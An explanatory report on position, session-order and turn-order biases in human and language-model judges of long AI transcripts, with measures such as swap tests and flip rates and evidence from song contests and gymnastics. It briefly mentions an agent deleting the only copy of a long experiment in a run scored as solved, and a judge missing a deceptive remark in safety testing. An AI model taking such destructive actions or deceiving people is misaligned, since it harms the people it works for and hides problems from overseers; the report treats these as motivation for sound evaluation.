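# Order and anchoring effects when people and language models judge long AI transcripts

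## What judging a long transcript involves, and what counts as an order effect

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused by the order in which the judge sees the material. Anchoring is a related effect in which a value seen beforehand pulls the judgment towards it. Psychologists studied both in people long before anyone used computer programs as judges. These effects matter for artificial intelligence because developers now base many decisions on judgments of very long transcripts, which record what a chatbot or an AI agent did over many exchanges.

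A transcript is the record of a conversation or an agent run, including any calls the AI system made to outside tools. It is made up of turns, and may have three of them or two hundred. In a conversation, a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. In an agent run, where a language model works through a task by itself, a turn is one step, which usually includes some reasoning, an action, and the result.

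Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to move a flight to Friday, or to refund it if that is impossible. The agent looks up the booking, checks the rules, offers a seat, takes the payment and confirms. The customer leaves after six turns, and a judge must decide whether the agent did well. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked judges this kind of question about conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a bank, a retailer and a telecom company. The judges received a criterion (friendliness, clarity, or whether the agent solved the problem), the agent's list of tools, the company's policy and the transcript. The airline's policy alone was 1,313 words long.

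### Who judges, and what the verdicts decide

Paid annotators do much of this work, often to produce training data. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, crowdworkers scored individual turns, then the whole conversation, and then gave preference labels based on those scores. Other projects recruit people with technical knowledge. Chang and colleagues, for example, recruited six annotators who were software engineers and computer scientists.

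Length limits what a human judge can do. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels for 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, because unaided annotation would have cost too much. Two people then reviewed each run, and the draft labels could have anchored their judgments. The conversations in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) were too long for annotators to read in full, so they read the first 25 turns to learn what each conversation was about, then only parts of the rest. Annotators following this procedure always see the opening but may never see a flaw in the middle, so a flaw's position can affect the verdict even before they weigh the evidence.

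The third kind of judge is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score, compare or label the output of an AI system. Companies use LLM judges when no automatic test can settle whether a run succeeded, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) explains. According to *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the scoring of training data, the decision to release a model and the ranking of successive versions all depend on their verdicts. Safety testing relies on them too. In Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a judge model scores each transcript and picks out the most worrying for people to read. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If the judge gave too little weight to a deceptive remark because it came in turn 4 of 40, people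 might well never read that transcript.

A judge can score one transcript by itself (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). Chang and colleagues used both methods. Their language models scored each transcript from 0 to 1 without seeing the alternative, while their human annotators had to pick one of two. People find this choice hard. On average, two annotators on the same panel agreed on 67.6% of pairs, where coin-tossing would give 50%, so a verdict can easily change for reasons unrelated to order.

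Pairwise and pointwise judging do not produce the same results, even from the same judge. Tang and colleagues ran 21 models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on 100 pairs of conversations using both methods. The two rankings of the judges correlated at 0.81, which allows for a fair number of changes in rank. Pairwise judging tests whether a judge can tell two conversations apart, while pointwise judging tests whether its scores mean anything without a comparison. Scoring one transcript per call also avoids having to choose which candidate comes first, but it produces ties. Of the 25 models that Chang and colleagues tested, the small model Qwen3-4B had the most ties, giving both transcripts the same score in 56.9% of pairs.

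### Candidate order, session order and turn order

The word "order" covers three different things in this work, and studies of one often get cited as evidence about another.

Candidate order is the order in which a judge sees the alternatives in a single comparison, and position bias is a tendency to prefer a candidate because of its place in that order. Session order is the order in which a judge goes through a batch of separate items, such as forty transcripts in an afternoon or in one long conversation with a model. A serial position effect occurs when an item's score depends on how early or late it comes in the session. Turn order is the order of events inside one transcript, and a turn-position effect occurs when the score depends on where in the transcript a given flaw or merit appears.

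An experimenter can shuffle candidates and sessions because neither candidate refers to the other and no session depends on an earlier one. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a study in which 21 evaluators worked through batches of ten conversations, each three to five turns long. The researchers shuffled both the competing responses and the conversations within each batch. Shuffling spreads order bias evenly, so the bias tends to cancel in the average, but it doesn't make any single verdict fairer. Counterbalancing does the same by showing each item in several fixed orders instead of a random one. Chang and colleagues randomized the order within their 1,000 pairs, then checked the result and found the intended winner in second place in 511 of them.

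Researchers can't shuffle the turns of a transcript this way, because a turn's meaning can depend on what came before it. For example, "Yes, go ahead" means nothing before the agent has made an offer. Some flaws also depend on order. Tang and colleagues built pairs of conversations about a reference document in which one conversation has a single flaw in a single turn. Two of their seven types of flaw are contradicting an earlier claim and forgetting an earlier instruction, and neither can occur in the opening turn. If the flawed reply were moved to the front, it would become a different mistake or no mistake.

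To test whether a flaw's position within a transcript affects judgments, a researcher has to write a new transcript with the flaw somewhere else. The new transcript may actually be better or worse than the old one, a problem the other two orders don't have.

### When unequal weight is a bias

An order effect, in the strict sense, is a change of verdict when the order changes and the merit does not. A transcript is no better for appearing on the left of the screen or for being the thirtieth judged that day, so changing the order of candidates in a comparison or of transcripts in a session leaves merit unchanged. Reordering the turns within a transcript can change its merit, so anyone claiming an order effect there has to argue that the merit stayed the same.

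In the airline example, suppose the agent tells the customer that the fare does not allow changes, when the policy says it does. If this happens in turn 1, the customer gives up on the Friday flight and asks for the refund, and five polite, competent turns lead to the wrong outcome. If it happens in turn 3 and the agent corrects itself in turn 4, the customer is confused for a minute. If it happens in the last turn, after the rebooking, the customer leaves with a false belief that nobody will correct. A judge could have good reasons to penalize either the early error or the late one most.

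The weight a judge gives each turn can change a transcript's overall score. Suppose five of six turns earn 5 points, one flawed turn earns 1, and the overall score is a weighted average with weights that add up to one. The score is then 5 minus 4 times the weight of the flawed turn. With equal weights, it is 4.33 wherever the flaw is. A judge who remembers the ending best might instead use weights that rise steadily from 1/21 for the first turn to 6/21 for the last. The score would then be 4.81 if the flaw is in the first turn and 3.86 if it is in the last.

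| Weights on turns 1 to 6 | Flaw in turn 1 | Flaw in turn 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal (each 1/6) | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Rising (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each divided by 21) | 4.81 | 3.86 |
| Falling (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, each divided by 21) | 3.86 | 4.81 |

Depending on the weighting, the same six turn scores produce overall scores almost a full point apart. Recency is extra weight on what comes last, and primacy is extra weight on what comes first. Real judges may not average at all, a question addressed by formal models of how people combine evidence. The table doesn't show which weighting is right. Equal weighting is also a choice, and probably a poor one for the airline conversation.

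Research on failed agent runs offers some quantitative support for weighting early errors more heavily. Zhao and colleagues studied agents that worked in a command-line terminal and ran on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They marked the error that decided the outcome of each failed run. In half the runs, that error had happened by step 7. The typical run was beyond rescue by about step 12 but showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 47 runs, with the decisive step a median of 28% of the way through. Only 6% of those decisive steps were file edits, but judges who tried to locate the failure put 31% of their labels on edits, where the wrong idea became visible in the code. These figures cannot show whether the judges favored edits because of recency or because edits are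 more conspicuous than the reading that precedes them.

Agents can still succeed after an early error, though. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, some of them 200 steps long. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. In runs with labels for every step, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This complicates the argument for giving early turns extra weight. A judge who marks every turn separately already takes points off later turns that an early error spoiled, so weighting the early turn more heavily penalizes the agent twice for the same error.

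A judge can estimate how much weight an error legitimately deserves by asking what would have happened without it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counts an error as decisive if correcting that one step would have turned failure into success, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and the later ones went properly. Such an error deserves a heavy penalty whichever turn it occurs in. The test works only when success and failure are clearly distinct, which is often true of agent tasks but rarely of ordinary conversations.

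How much weight a late turn should get also depends on the criterion. Chang and colleagues told their judges to assess task resolution by the outcome and friendliness by the manner. For task resolution, a final turn in which the agent books the wrong flight can properly outweigh five good ones. It is much harder to justify giving a cold reply more weight in turn 5 than in turn 2. Even a judge of outcomes can give the middle too little weight. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, in a run that the benchmark counted as solved.

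Giving some turns more weight than others is therefore not in itself a bias. The clearest evidence of bias comes from transcripts whose turns don't depend on each other, such as six unrelated questions with one wrong answer that nobody mentions again. The wrong answer does the same harm wherever it appears, so a score that changes with its position needs an explanation. Long agent runs are far from meeting this condition, because every step builds on the last.

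### How researchers measure the effects

The swap test is the standard tool for detecting effects of candidate order. The judge compares a pair of answers, then compares the same pair again with their positions exchanged. If the same answer wins both times, the judgment is consistent. If the answer in first position wins both times, the judge has shown primacy; if the answer in second position does, it has shown recency. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, using answers to benchmark questions rather than long transcripts. The procedure doesn't depend on length, and *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) applies it to whole dialogues, keeping only the pairs on which all five of its judges were consistent.

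The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when only the order, or the material that came before, changes. In a swap test with no ties, it is one minus the share of consistent pairs. Random choice also produces flips. A judge who always picks the first candidate has a flip rate of 100%, but one who tosses a coin still has a rate of 50% with no preference for either position. To check that apparent position bias was not random variation, Shi and colleagues also gave each model identical prompts three times and recorded how often it repeated its most frequent choice. The direction of the flips helps too, since a coin-tosser's will split about evenly between first place and second. Flip rates from two studies are seldom comparable, because a set full of close contests will produce more flips than a set of obvious ones.

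A version of the same measure applies to session order. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Opus 4.6, for yes-or-no verdicts on 63 short items (pieces of code, forum comments and meals). Each model judged each item ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after each of several series of earlier verdicts, which varied in kind and length. The most frequent answer after a series differed from the most frequent answer in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of 8,387 comparisons.

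A flip rate doesn't measure the size of a shift, and it misses any shift too small to turn a yes into a no. Cohen's d measures the size of an average difference by dividing it by a standard deviation, which lets researchers compare effects on different scales. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Temkit's data, the average shift in the probability of an answer was about five percentage points and d was 0.17 in absolute value, so the standard deviation of the shifts was about six times their average. A judge can have a high flip rate and a d near zero, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in d but all flips count toward the flip rate. Temkit divides by the standard deviation of the shifts, while other researchers divide by that of the scores themselves, and the two methods can give quite different values for the same data.

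Then there is the question of how sure anyone can be. Calling a model again is cheap, and it is easy to collect a thousand verdicts on fifty transcripts and compute a confidence interval as if there were a thousand independent observations. There are fifty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. With n items and K calls on each, the variance of the average is

(variance between items + variance between calls / K) / n.

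Making more calls per item shrinks the second term but not the first. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong answers and items of evenly spread difficulty, going from one call to two removes a third of the variance. More calls can remove at most two thirds, and reducing it further requires new items. Related items also add less information than independent ones. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Tang and colleagues treat all verdicts on one pair of conversations as a cluster because an ambiguous pair will mislead many judges at once.

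A common remedy is to resample whole items: draw items at random with replacement, keep every verdict on each item drawn, recompute the effect, and repeat this many times to see how much the estimate varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes this as a standard function. Temkit estimates that the 8,387 comparisons carry about as much information as 870 independent ones. For forum comments, a test that treated every comparison as independent put the probability of chance alone producing so large a shift at less than one in ten million. Resampling the 21 comments gave a 95% interval for d from −0.23 to +0.01, which includes zero.

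## Which answer or conversation is shown first

Position bias can favor the first candidate in a comparison (primacy) or the second (recency). Suppose a company compares two versions of its support agent on 1,000 customer conversations and always lists the new version second. A judge with a recency bias will report an improvement even if the versions are equally good.

Some published test sets show the better answer first in every item, so a judge that favors the first answer would look accurate on them. CALM, a benchmark for biases in LLM judges, is ordered this way, and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had to shuffle the answers before they could use it. The standard loading code for RewardBench, another common test of judges, also puts every preferred answer first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*,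 randomized that order.

### Three measures of position bias

Shi and colleagues reduce the results of a swap test to three numbers. Repetition stability is their check for random variation. If the judge answers prompt j a total of n_j times and gives its most frequent answer m_j times, then over N prompts

repetition stability = (m_1/n_1 + m_2/n_2 + … + m_N/n_N) / N.

A judge who answers "first, first, second" to a prompt scores 2/3 on it.

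The swap test itself gives

position consistency = consistent pairs / all valid pairs.

Preference fairness measures direction. Leaving ties aside, let p be the number of pairs in which first place wins both times, and r the number in which second place does. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs,

raw score = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p),

and rescale the result so that −1 means pure primacy and +1 pure recency. The formula is simpler than it looks. Since r² − p² equals (r + p)(r − p), the raw score is just r − p, and for n pairs the rescaled score is

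preference fairness = (r − p) / n.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each in both orders. It picks the same candidate both times in 80 pairs, whichever is shown first in 15 and whichever is shown second in 5. Position consistency is then 0.80, the flip rate is 20% and preference fairness is −0.10. If the 20 inconsistent pairs were split 10 and 10, preference fairness would be 0, but the verdict would still depend on the order in a fifth of the pairs.

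Many studies have each pair judged only once, in random order, and report how often the item shown first wins and how often the item shown second wins. The gap between the two shares estimates the minimum flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that would change if the order were swapped. If the second item wins 60% of the time and the first wins 40%, at least 20% of the verdicts would change.

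### What Shi and colleagues found

The 15 judges were models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared models' answers with a fixed baseline answer on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight tasks, such as writing, math and roleplay. It had answers from 30 models, and the baseline came from the small model Vicuna-13B. DevBench covers software design, with eight questions in each of 14 tasks. It had answers from ten models, and the baseline came from a person. The judges gave more than 150,000 verdicts across the 22 tasks.

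Random variation did not explain the flips. Most judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and the best were above 0.95, even though the researchers used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. Position consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku's position consistency fell to 0.23, with a preference fairness of 0.75, so it flipped on about 77 of every 100 pairs and nearly always chose whichever answer came second when it did.

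The same judge could behave differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both almost neutral on MT-Bench (0.02 and 0.01), but on DevBench GPT-4 leaned towards the answer shown first (−0.13) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards the one shown second (0.22). Llama 4 Scout, tested in a supplementary set, had a consistency of 0.79 on MT-Bench and 0.12 on DevBench. Measuring a judge's bias on one task and correcting for it on another may therefore make the bias worse.

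Four of the judges also had to choose the best of three answers. Each answer appeared once in each position over three prompts, and a judge counted as consistent only if it chose the same answer all three times. Consistency fell from 0.76 with two candidates to 0.68 with three for GPT-4o, from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a judge that picks at random is consistent half the time with two candidates and only one time in nine with three. Allowing for that, the stronger judges did about as well with three candidates as with two.

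### Close contests flip most

To find out what drives the bias, Shi and colleagues ran a regression that adds and drops explanatory variables one at a time, scoring each version by its fit and number of variables. For position consistency across both benchmarks, leaving out the judge's identity worsened that score by about 1,520 points, and leaving out the quality gap between the answers worsened it by about 670. Leaving out the task or the model that wrote the answer worsened it by only 50 to 70 points each. The final version included no length variables. For preference fairness, the final version included answer length, but leaving it out worsened the score by only 15 points, compared with 230 for the quality gap.

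The quality-gap result follows partly from how the gap was calculated. The gap is the distance between a candidate's win rate and one half, where the win rate comes from the judge's own verdicts and every flip counts as half a win for each side. If a candidate has w consistent wins and l consistent losses in n pairs, its gap is |w − l| / 2n, which cannot exceed half the position consistency. A judge with a consistency of 0.4 therefore cannot produce a gap above 0.2, however good one of the answers is. Some link between a large gap and high consistency would appear even if quality had no influence on flips.

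Other evidence still makes the conclusion credible. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4's position bias almost disappeared when it compared two models of very different ability. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, whose pairs have a reference verdict. The judges' first verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order left the verdict unchanged, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where the verdict flipped, which is about what guessing would produce.

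Position bias is less harmful for some purposes than the raw flip rates suggest, because the order will rarely hide a large difference between two agents. But developers often compare successive versions of one system, which are usually close in quality.

### From the judges of 2023 to those of 2026

The first studies of LLM judges reported large position biases, but the direction varied by model. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), GPT-4 tended to favor the first response and ChatGPT the second. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The smallest model picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, and the other two did so in 18% and 21%. When the largest model did this, it picked the summary shown first 94% of the time. These results are still cited, but they are not a sound basis for estimating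 a current model's bias.

Lukassen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of older and newer judges. They swapped the answers in 439 pairs, on questions ranging from code to roleplay, and also sent every original prompt twice to see how often verdicts changed without a swap. Subtracting those changes from the changes after a swap leaves the changes due to order. Order changed 37 verdicts per 100 pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, but no more than 6 for any of the five judges from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B).

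Norman and colleagues found a similar trend in models released up to early 2026, with wide differences between them. They ran 17 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which covers mathematics, coding, writing and analysis. On average the judges flipped 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. A selection:

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
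| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may not hold for a judge that reasons at length before answering. They also report a bias score, which is the difference between the first position's win rate and one half. For Qwen 3 8B it was 0.192. Without ties, this score cannot exceed half the flip rate, but here it exceeds the full flip rate. Ties may explain this, but the flip rates are easier to interpret.

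Qwen 3 8B also shows why repeating a prompt cannot replace swapping the answers. Of all the judges, it was the most likely to give the same verdict when it saw the same prompt again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most likely to change its verdict on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped.

Other results from 2026 are much less reassuring. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models make 8,000 blind comparisons of dictionary definitions, some from five established dictionaries and some written by the models themselves. The models chose definition A 65.7% of the time. If each definition came first equally often, at least 31% of the verdicts would have changed after a swap. However, definitions are very different from long transcripts, and position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality,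 as two competent definitions of one word may be.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), three models judged 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers shown in random order. The second answer won 53.1% of the time with GPT-5.1, 52.1% with Gemini 3 Flash and 61.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had removed every question with an objectively correct answer, so more of the judgments were matters of taste. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where the judges compared summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. It favored whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs, and it favored the second summary in 68 and the first in 38.

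As in 2023, studies disagree about which position model judges favour. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test whose judges include older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, found a bias towards the first position in every language and on every criterion. When the judges saw English pairs in both orders, they chose whichever item came first both times in 18.9% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 2.2%. The bias was about three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness, so a judge that scores several qualities may be biased on some and nearly neutral on others. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three (Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3) chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

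The best judges of 2026 have little position bias on ordinary pairs of answers, but a low rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere, and cheaper judges can still be badly biased. The clearest example of a biased cheaper judge comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who tested eight typed decision models. These models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges. All eight were biased by position, by as much as 24 verdicts per 100. Counting only changed verdicts understates the effect, because on roughly a fifth of the prompts, swapping the answers moved a typical model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing the winner. Those shifts would matter to a developer who used the probability as a reward in training.

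### Labels, instructions and the way a verdict is read

Small details of the prompt change the size of the bias. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey, founding engineer of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports tests on models from around 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eight models together picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. Rewording the prompt or changing the label from "Response A" to "(A)" could shift this preference by 5 to 10 percentage points. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points but often didn't eliminate it. Part of the apparent preference for a position is therefore a preference for a label, and a swap test that moves the answers but not the labels cannot separate the two effects.

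Telling the judge to be fair did not reliably reduce position bias. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points. In one setup that had been fairly balanced, the same kind of instruction reduced option A's share of choices to 26.6%. The effects differed with other labels. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but all eight typed decision models were still biased. They did not run the test without the instruction, so the LLM judges' low rates are not evidence that it works.

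Padolsey also varied the order of the criteria. The average clarity score was about 3.5% lower when the judge scored clarity last. Swapping the candidates would not reveal this effect, because it comes from the order of the criteria, and it can also affect pointwise scores. In one case, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, and 4 out of 5 when it scored the other criteria too.

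The way software extracts the verdict can distort the measured flip rate. Some evaluation tools check which verdict the judge is most likely to begin with, instead of letting it write an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the two methods on 924 pairs where the judge did not open with a verdict. Checking only the likely opening gave a flip rate of 89.7%, against 47.5% when the judge wrote its full reply. Accuracy hardly changed in most conditions, so an evaluator would have no obvious sign that the flip rate was wrong. Typed decision models also answer without writing anything. That may be one reason for their stronger bias, although Lukassen and colleagues could not separate it from the effects of fine-tuning and the request format.

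The bias can also depend on what the candidates look like. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that received two identical plain texts called every pair a tie, in both orders. When one candidate displayed citations and the other didn't, the results depended on the order. A judge that passes a test on identical texts can therefore still be biased on real pairs, especially if one transcript is full of links and tool output and the other is mostly prose.

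### Are people any better?

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best side-by-side comparison of people and models on conversations. Judges chose between two responses, one placed above the other, in spoken dialogues with voice assistants that lasted about three turns. The human judges, recruited on a crowdwork platform and through a public link, made 1,602 usable comparisons. They chose the top response 49.1% of the time and the bottom one 50.9%, a difference of −1.76 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the top response by 4.74 points. The other two models, GPT-4o Realtime (+2.89) and Qwen-Omni-Turbo (−2.96), showed no statistically significant preference.

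The data are too thin to conclude that people are unbiased and Gemini is not. The 95% interval for the human judges runs from about −7 to +4 points, so people could lean toward the bottom response more than Gemini leans toward the top. The interval for the 6.5-point difference between people and Gemini just reaches zero. Individual people may also be biased even though their average is near zero, since some may favor the top response and others the bottom. A swap test on each person would show this, but people remember what they have read, so their second judgment of a pair wouldn't be independent of the first.

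Large sets of human preference data mostly don't show whether people favor an answer because of its position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training chatbots, annotators preferred the second response by 5.1 percentage points. On the same scale, the model judges in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues favored the second response by 6.2 points (GPT-5.1), 4.2 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 22.4 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5), so the human figure falls between those of the two less biased models. But the human preference may not be position bias. The dataset's creators could not rule out that stronger models had written more of the second responses, and the finished data cannot show which explanation is right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the same point about model judges, whose verdicts alone cannot separate the quality of the answers from the judge's preference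 for how they are presented unless the evaluator designs the comparisons to do so. To separate out the effect of position, it is enough to randomize the order of the answers.

Randomizing the order after people have judged cannot show whether order affected their choices, and it can produce a misleading human baseline. Wedgwood and colleagues took their pairs from existing human datasets and assigned the first and second places at random. People's choices then split almost exactly 50–50 because the new order was unrelated to what the annotators saw. The human figures in *PerSo* are flawed for a different reason, since the correct answer was in second place in most of the items people received. All of this evidence is compatible with people favoring one place by a few points or not at all.

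### Does the bias grow with length?

Shi and colleagues found almost no relationship between prompt length and position bias, but their result applies only to the range of lengths in their benchmark answers. It doesn't show whether position bias changes when each candidate is a 200-step agent run and the judge reads all of the first run before starting the second.

The regression could also miss an effect of length. If long transcripts made judges miss the difference between a good run and a slightly worse one, their verdicts would become less consistent, and the quality gap, which the researchers calculated from those verdicts, would shrink. The regression would then attribute the flips to the small gap rather than to length, which caused them. This could easily happen with pairs like those in RankJudge, where two long conversations differ in a single flawed turn.

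The finding supports a narrower claim, that extra words alone don't cause flips among ordinary answers. If judges flip more often on long transcripts, the first thing to check is whether they can still tell the candidates apart.

Research on longer material is only beginning. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports swap tests on pairs of long texts, in which inconsistency varied substantially between models and between datasets. Some judges could not give a valid score because the outputs, reference material and scoring guide together were too long for the model to read. A judge of a single long transcript can also reach this limit, but a pairwise judge reaches it sooner because it must read two.

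*AgentLens* (2026) comes closest to this report's subject, with side-by-side reviews of runs by coding agents. The judge scored how much better Agent 2 was than Agent 1, so a judge without position bias should give the same number with the opposite sign when the runs are swapped. The researchers swapped the order in a close comparison, between runs by the same model (GLM-5.1), and in an easy one, between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku with its reasoning switched off. All five metrics favored the same runs after the swap. The researchers concluded that order effects were secondary in these checks, but noted that the checks did not rule them out.

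The caution is justified because the test measured averages, in which opposite shifts cancel. Such shifts may not matter for ranking two agents over hundreds of tasks, but they matter a great deal when each verdict becomes a training example or determines whether a person reads the run. Changing the judge had a visible effect, which swapping the order of the runs does not correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked different winners in 23% of comparisons of the same runs. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own model family, and in 5%, each preferred the agent from the other judge's family.

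## Early and late items in a human rater's session

A person who judges a batch of transcripts may score the same transcript differently depending on when it comes up. Much of the evidence for this serial position effect comes from song contests and sports championships, because they publish their juries' scores along with the order of appearance.

Scores that rise over a session don't prove that position affects them, since the later items may be better. *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) points out that gymnastics coaches put their best performer last, so late gymnasts would outscore early ones even with a fair jury. If the order is random, early and late items will be equally good on average over many sessions, and any difference in their average scores must have something to do with position.

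Randomizing the order of items doesn't show why position matters. Judges may tire and become careless, or they may improve with practice. Either change can shift the average score or affect only the number of mistakes. To tell the two apart, a researcher can give the same items to some judges early and to others late, then compare their scores with a trusted reference. Errors should grow over the session if judges are tiring and shrink if they are learning. If a judge's standard is drifting, the errors will be mostly in one direction.

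### Juries that favor later performers

*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that scores rose with later positions in the running order in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure skating championships.

*Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) analyzed two contests that drew the running order by lot. In New Wave, a contest for young pop singers, 10 to 15 judges each hold up a score as soon as a performance ends. Over 12 years of results, the correlation between a later place in the running order and a better rank was 0.19. Performing last instead of first improved a singer's expected rank by about 19% of the field, or nearly three places among 16 singers. Running order explained only 3.5% of the variation in ranks. The correlation for 2013 was suspiciously strong, at 0.62, but leaving that year out lowered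 the overall figure only to 0.15.

In the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, the correlation was 0.21 for viewers' votes and 0.14 for professional juries. The jury correlation was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it probably doesn't conflict with the New Wave result, which is well within its 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.33. The interval is wide because there were only 101 Eurovision entries. The difference between juries and viewers was also well within what chance would produce, so these data give no reason to think that professionals resist the effect better.

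The results from gymnastics are harder to reconcile. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) analyzed 862 men's and 572 women's routines from individual finals at 18 championships, where officials draw the order by lot. Women gained 0.01 to 0.03 points, on a 10-point score for execution, for each place later they performed, while men gained nothing. At the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor and Aly Raisman tied on the balance beam, and Raisman took the bronze medal because her execution score was higher. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last, six places later, which gave Raisman an estimated advantage of 0.06 to 0.18 points. Ponor would have won the medal with 0.01 points more.

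The difference between men and women may come from the judges, who score artistry only in the women's events and so have more room for subjective judgment there. It may also come from the athletes, since those who perform later know what score they need. Joustra and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Singers who perform later can also watch the earlier acts and try harder, so even a random draw does not guarantee that early and late performances are equally good. Transcripts don't have this problem, because they are finished before rating starts.

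Joustra and colleagues also cite Page and Page's study of the *Idol* television series, which again found that later performers did better. Earlier gymnastics studies contradicted each other, and several used rounds in which coaches could choose the order. Eurovision results from 2013 on have a similar flaw, because producers now arrange the songs to make a better show.

In figure skating, the best skaters of the first round skate late in the second, so judges can infer from the skating order how each skater did earlier. Courty's *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* shows that judges rely on those earlier results even though their instructions forbid it. A company would create the same problem if it sorted transcripts by an automatic score, worst first, before sending them to raters. Once the raters noticed the pattern, a transcript's position would be a hint about what score to give.

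### The calibration account

Unkelbach, Ostheimer and colleagues (2012), in *A calibration explanation of serial position effects in evaluative judgments*, proposed a theory that covers both good and bad performances. It starts from the fact that judges have to turn what they see into a category, such as a grade from A to F. To do this they need some idea of the range of performances, which they don't have at the start of a series.

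If a professor gives the first student of the day an A and the next student is far better, both get the same grade because there is no higher one. If the professor fails the first student, every equally weak student must fail as well. A grade of B, C or D leaves room on both sides. A professor who wants to be consistent will therefore avoid the extremes at first and use them more freely once the range of performances is clear. This helps bad students who go early and hurts good ones, who get a B where they would later have got an A.

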